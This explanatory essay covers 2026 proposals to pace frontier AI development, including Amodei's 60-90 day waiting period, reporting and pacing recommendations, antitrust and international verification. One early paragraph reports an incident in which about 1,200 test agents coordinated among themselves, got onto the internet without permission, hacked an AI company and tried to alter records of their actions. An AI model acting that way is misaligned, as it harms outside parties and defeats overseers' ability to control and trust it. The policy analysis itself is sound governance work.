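On 4 June Anthropic became the first leading laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing. It did not offer to stop on its own, but expected to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. An agreement would have to specify what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. The company thought AI might come to build its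 own successors without people, but did not consider this inevitable. It wanted a way to pause in case step 2, the acceleration, became uncontrollable.

SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that 1,134 employees of AI companies, including Dario Amodei, published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July. They saw a real risk that AI would improve too fast for people to understand or control it, a concern that covers steps 2 to 4 of the argument. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. The Decoder noted that they wanted the ability to slow development and did not call for a pause. OpenAI endorsed the letter but said the world might need to slow AI "at some point in the future", in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's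 *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

By September, Amodei thought the time had come. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident at OpenAI, which had given about 1,200 agents separate cybersecurity tests. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, hacked the AI company Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of their actions. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

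The September recommendations of Chan and colleagues address all of the last four steps. They have three parts:

- **Reporting.** Companies would tell governments and auditors how much of their research AI does, how fast their models are improving, and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI. Economists need that last figure to estimate whether the feedback loop can sustain itself.
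- **Pacing.** Governments would prepare ways to limit automated research, such as making companies meet safety conditions before continuing, capping how much capabilities may rise in a given period, or pausing particular work in a data centre.
- **Preparation.** Governments would write emergency plans for a loss of control or a sudden shock to jobs, and learn to respond faster.

Amodei set out the most detailed plan on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed that the law require companies to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit it to outside testing, and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as an employee. Under his plan, the government could block a release, a training run or a company's internal use of a model if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public. He still called a general pause "infeasible and undesirable".

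His plan also includes a speed limit. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei says AI cannot yet build its successors without human intervention and understanding, but may be able to soon. His speed limit is therefore meant to stop steps 1 and 2 from being completed before people are ready.

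### What the wait does to the loop

The wait sets a minimum generation time. If a model cannot help build another until 60 days after its own training, a chain in which each model helps build the next can have at most about six links a year. A 90-day wait allows about four. This calculation uses Amodei's numbers but is not his own. According to Ord's theorem, singular growth needs infinitely many loops in a finite time, so the wait rules it out.

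A wait between generations does not rule out very fast exponential growth, because it limits how often gains come but not how large they are. If each generation doubles capability, four generations a year multiply it by 16 and six multiply it by 64. Software efficiency now doubles about every 4.5 months, so four to six doublings a year could still be 1.5 to 2.3 times as fast as today's progress. If each generation brought three doublings instead of one, progress could be about five to seven times as fast as today. Chan and colleagues suggest a cap on how much capabilities may rise in a year. This would limit growth directly, though regulators would first have to agree on how to measure capability.

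Training time would slow the chain further. If a training run takes three months and the wait adds two or three more, only about two generations fit into a year. The limit of four to six generations a year matters mainly if AI makes training much shorter.

During the wait, a laboratory's researchers could keep working with the previous model. How much the wait slowed their research would depend on how fast models were improving. The table assumes that AI's contribution to research grows steadily, and treats 60 and 90 days as two and three months.

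| AI's contribution to research doubles every | What a model 60 days old contributes, compared with the newest | 90 days old |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 84% | 77% |
| 4 months | 71% | 59% |
| 2 months | 50% | 35% |
| 1 month | 25% | 13% |

The wait holds back little progress when AI is improving slowly and a great deal during an intelligence explosion, which is useful in a safety rule. Amodei compares it to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the chain reaction under control.

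The delays predicted so far are short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days starting in January 2027 would delay full automation of AI research by about 2 months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated a delay of about four months for superintelligence. They explain that research continues with the last model the company was allowed to use, which is only slightly behind. In September Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two", but on these estimates a 60-day wait alone would gain much less. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

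Lifland also generously assumed that the wait would apply to every improvement, however small, but Amodei's wording covers only "significantly greater capabilities". Suppose the threshold were a 10% gain over the previous model. A company that made its model 9% better every week would never have to wait, and after a year its model would be about 88 times as capable. Regulators could close this loophole by comparing each model with the last one that went through a full wait.

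### Is 60 to 90 days long enough?

The proposed wait may be long enough for testing. METR's staff spent 78 days inside Anthropic in the autumn, which would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. But they were measuring the pace of research. Showing that a particular model will not deceive its owners may be harder, and extra days help only if testers know what to look for. METR has said that Anthropic's evidence was far from enough to rule out misalignment.

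Legislatures need much longer. If a law takes two years to pass, companies could go through 8 to 12 generations in the meantime. In the June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The wait could still help if an existing law let an agency act on what testers found, because the agency would not need a new law for each model. This is why Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare before an explosion starts.

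Some defences cannot be prepared quickly. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture each dose of vaccine and give it to a patient.

The labour market would gain least. A worker who spent two years retraining would also see 8 to 12 generations pass. The wait would delay later models but would not slow employers' adoption of the current one, because it restricts only the use of a new model to improve other models. Once the model had passed any tests required for release, customers could use it to replace staff while the laboratory that built it was still waiting.

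### Who gains from a slowdown?

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture". He meant that Anthropic was shaping the rules to suit itself. A large company can afford audits and evaluators that might put a small one out of business. Critics also have reason to suspect the timing, since Anthropic made its June call while preparing to go public, as Fortune (2026) noted.

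Some details of Amodei's proposal don't fit the accusation. In passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he says that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that obeying a federal law should not protect AI companies from lawsuits. A company seeking protection would normally want the opposite. Whoever trained the most capable model would also have to wait, which would give rivals time to catch up. But rules can be abused whatever their author's motives. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed powers to slow every company except a favoured one.

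Antitrust law is an obstacle to laboratories agreeing to wait without legislation. Competitors who agree to hold back a product may be acting as a cartel, even if their reason is safety. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. That month the legislators behind three state AI safety laws urged the laboratories to work together on pacing anyway, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). A wait required by law would largely avoid the problem, because no company would need to make a deal with a rival.

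### Rivals abroad

An American law would not bind a Chinese laboratory. Anthropic warned in June that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only let the least careful developers catch up. Amodei replies that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and that it can slow China by other means, such as export controls on chips. His argument seems plausible for a delay of a few months.

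Lifland thinks a few months would achieve too little, because people need many years to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe and the American lead is nowhere near that long. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. He and Amodei both want to slow down, but they disagree about how hard step 4, keeping control, will be. The United States might manage alone if a year or two of work would nearly solve the problem, but an agreement with China is hard to avoid if it would take ten years.

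Any such agreement would need inspection. Anthropic wrote that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and use general-purpose equipment, and that whoever secretly carried on could take the lead. It cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that countries can verify such agreements, but added that such arrangements took decades to build.

A waiting period would be even harder to check from outside, because inspectors would need to know which model a laboratory's researchers were using, not just whether its chips were running. Evaluators inside the company could examine records of model use, much as bank supervisors work alongside bank staff. They would also need the right to publish what they found. Although Anthropic had invited METR in, it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

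### The cost of waiting, and the case that nothing needs slowing

Waiting could also delay medical cures. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If the wait postponed those cures by four months, some patients would die who would otherwise have lived. Those deaths have to be weighed against the harm that a few months of testing might prevent, and nobody can estimate either well. But critics cannot easily argue both that the wait would barely delay AI and that it would delay the benefits for years.

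Others doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he saw no real cause for concern and expected AI to keep progressing: "Maybe things will speed up; maybe it won't." In the same article, Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, accused the big AI companies of jumping on a "hype train". Both were responding to Anthropic's June announcement. METR later judged that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had been. That finding weakens the claim that nothing has changed, but it does not show that the acceleration will continue.

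This objection is stronger against a long pause than against the wait. If new models never speed up research much, making researchers use a two-month-old model would slow them only slightly, as the first row of the table suggests. Mandatory audits and a power to block training would still be burdensome, so they need a separate justification. The incident at OpenAI provides some justification, since the agents caused harm without any intelligence explosion.

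### What was binding by December 2026

None of the four proposals had legal force. Anthropic's June call and the July letter were requests, Chan and colleagues made recommendations, and Amodei published an outline for a law. A separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, was before Congress in July, according to Cristina Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026). In September, McDaniel's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI but might not do so quickly. Amodei's November proposals met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026).

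California and New York had enacted AI safety laws, but Chan and colleagues found that existing reporting rules either did not adequately cover AI that companies use in their own research or did not specify what to measure. The White House had also backed the idea of embedded evaluators in the Accord on Super Intelligence.

Anthropic voluntarily postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and used the time to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Lifland estimated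 that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continued in the meantime, though he thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using new frontier models to improve their successors, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if the company kept to it throughout, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and may lengthen it, but no law prevents the company from dropping it.
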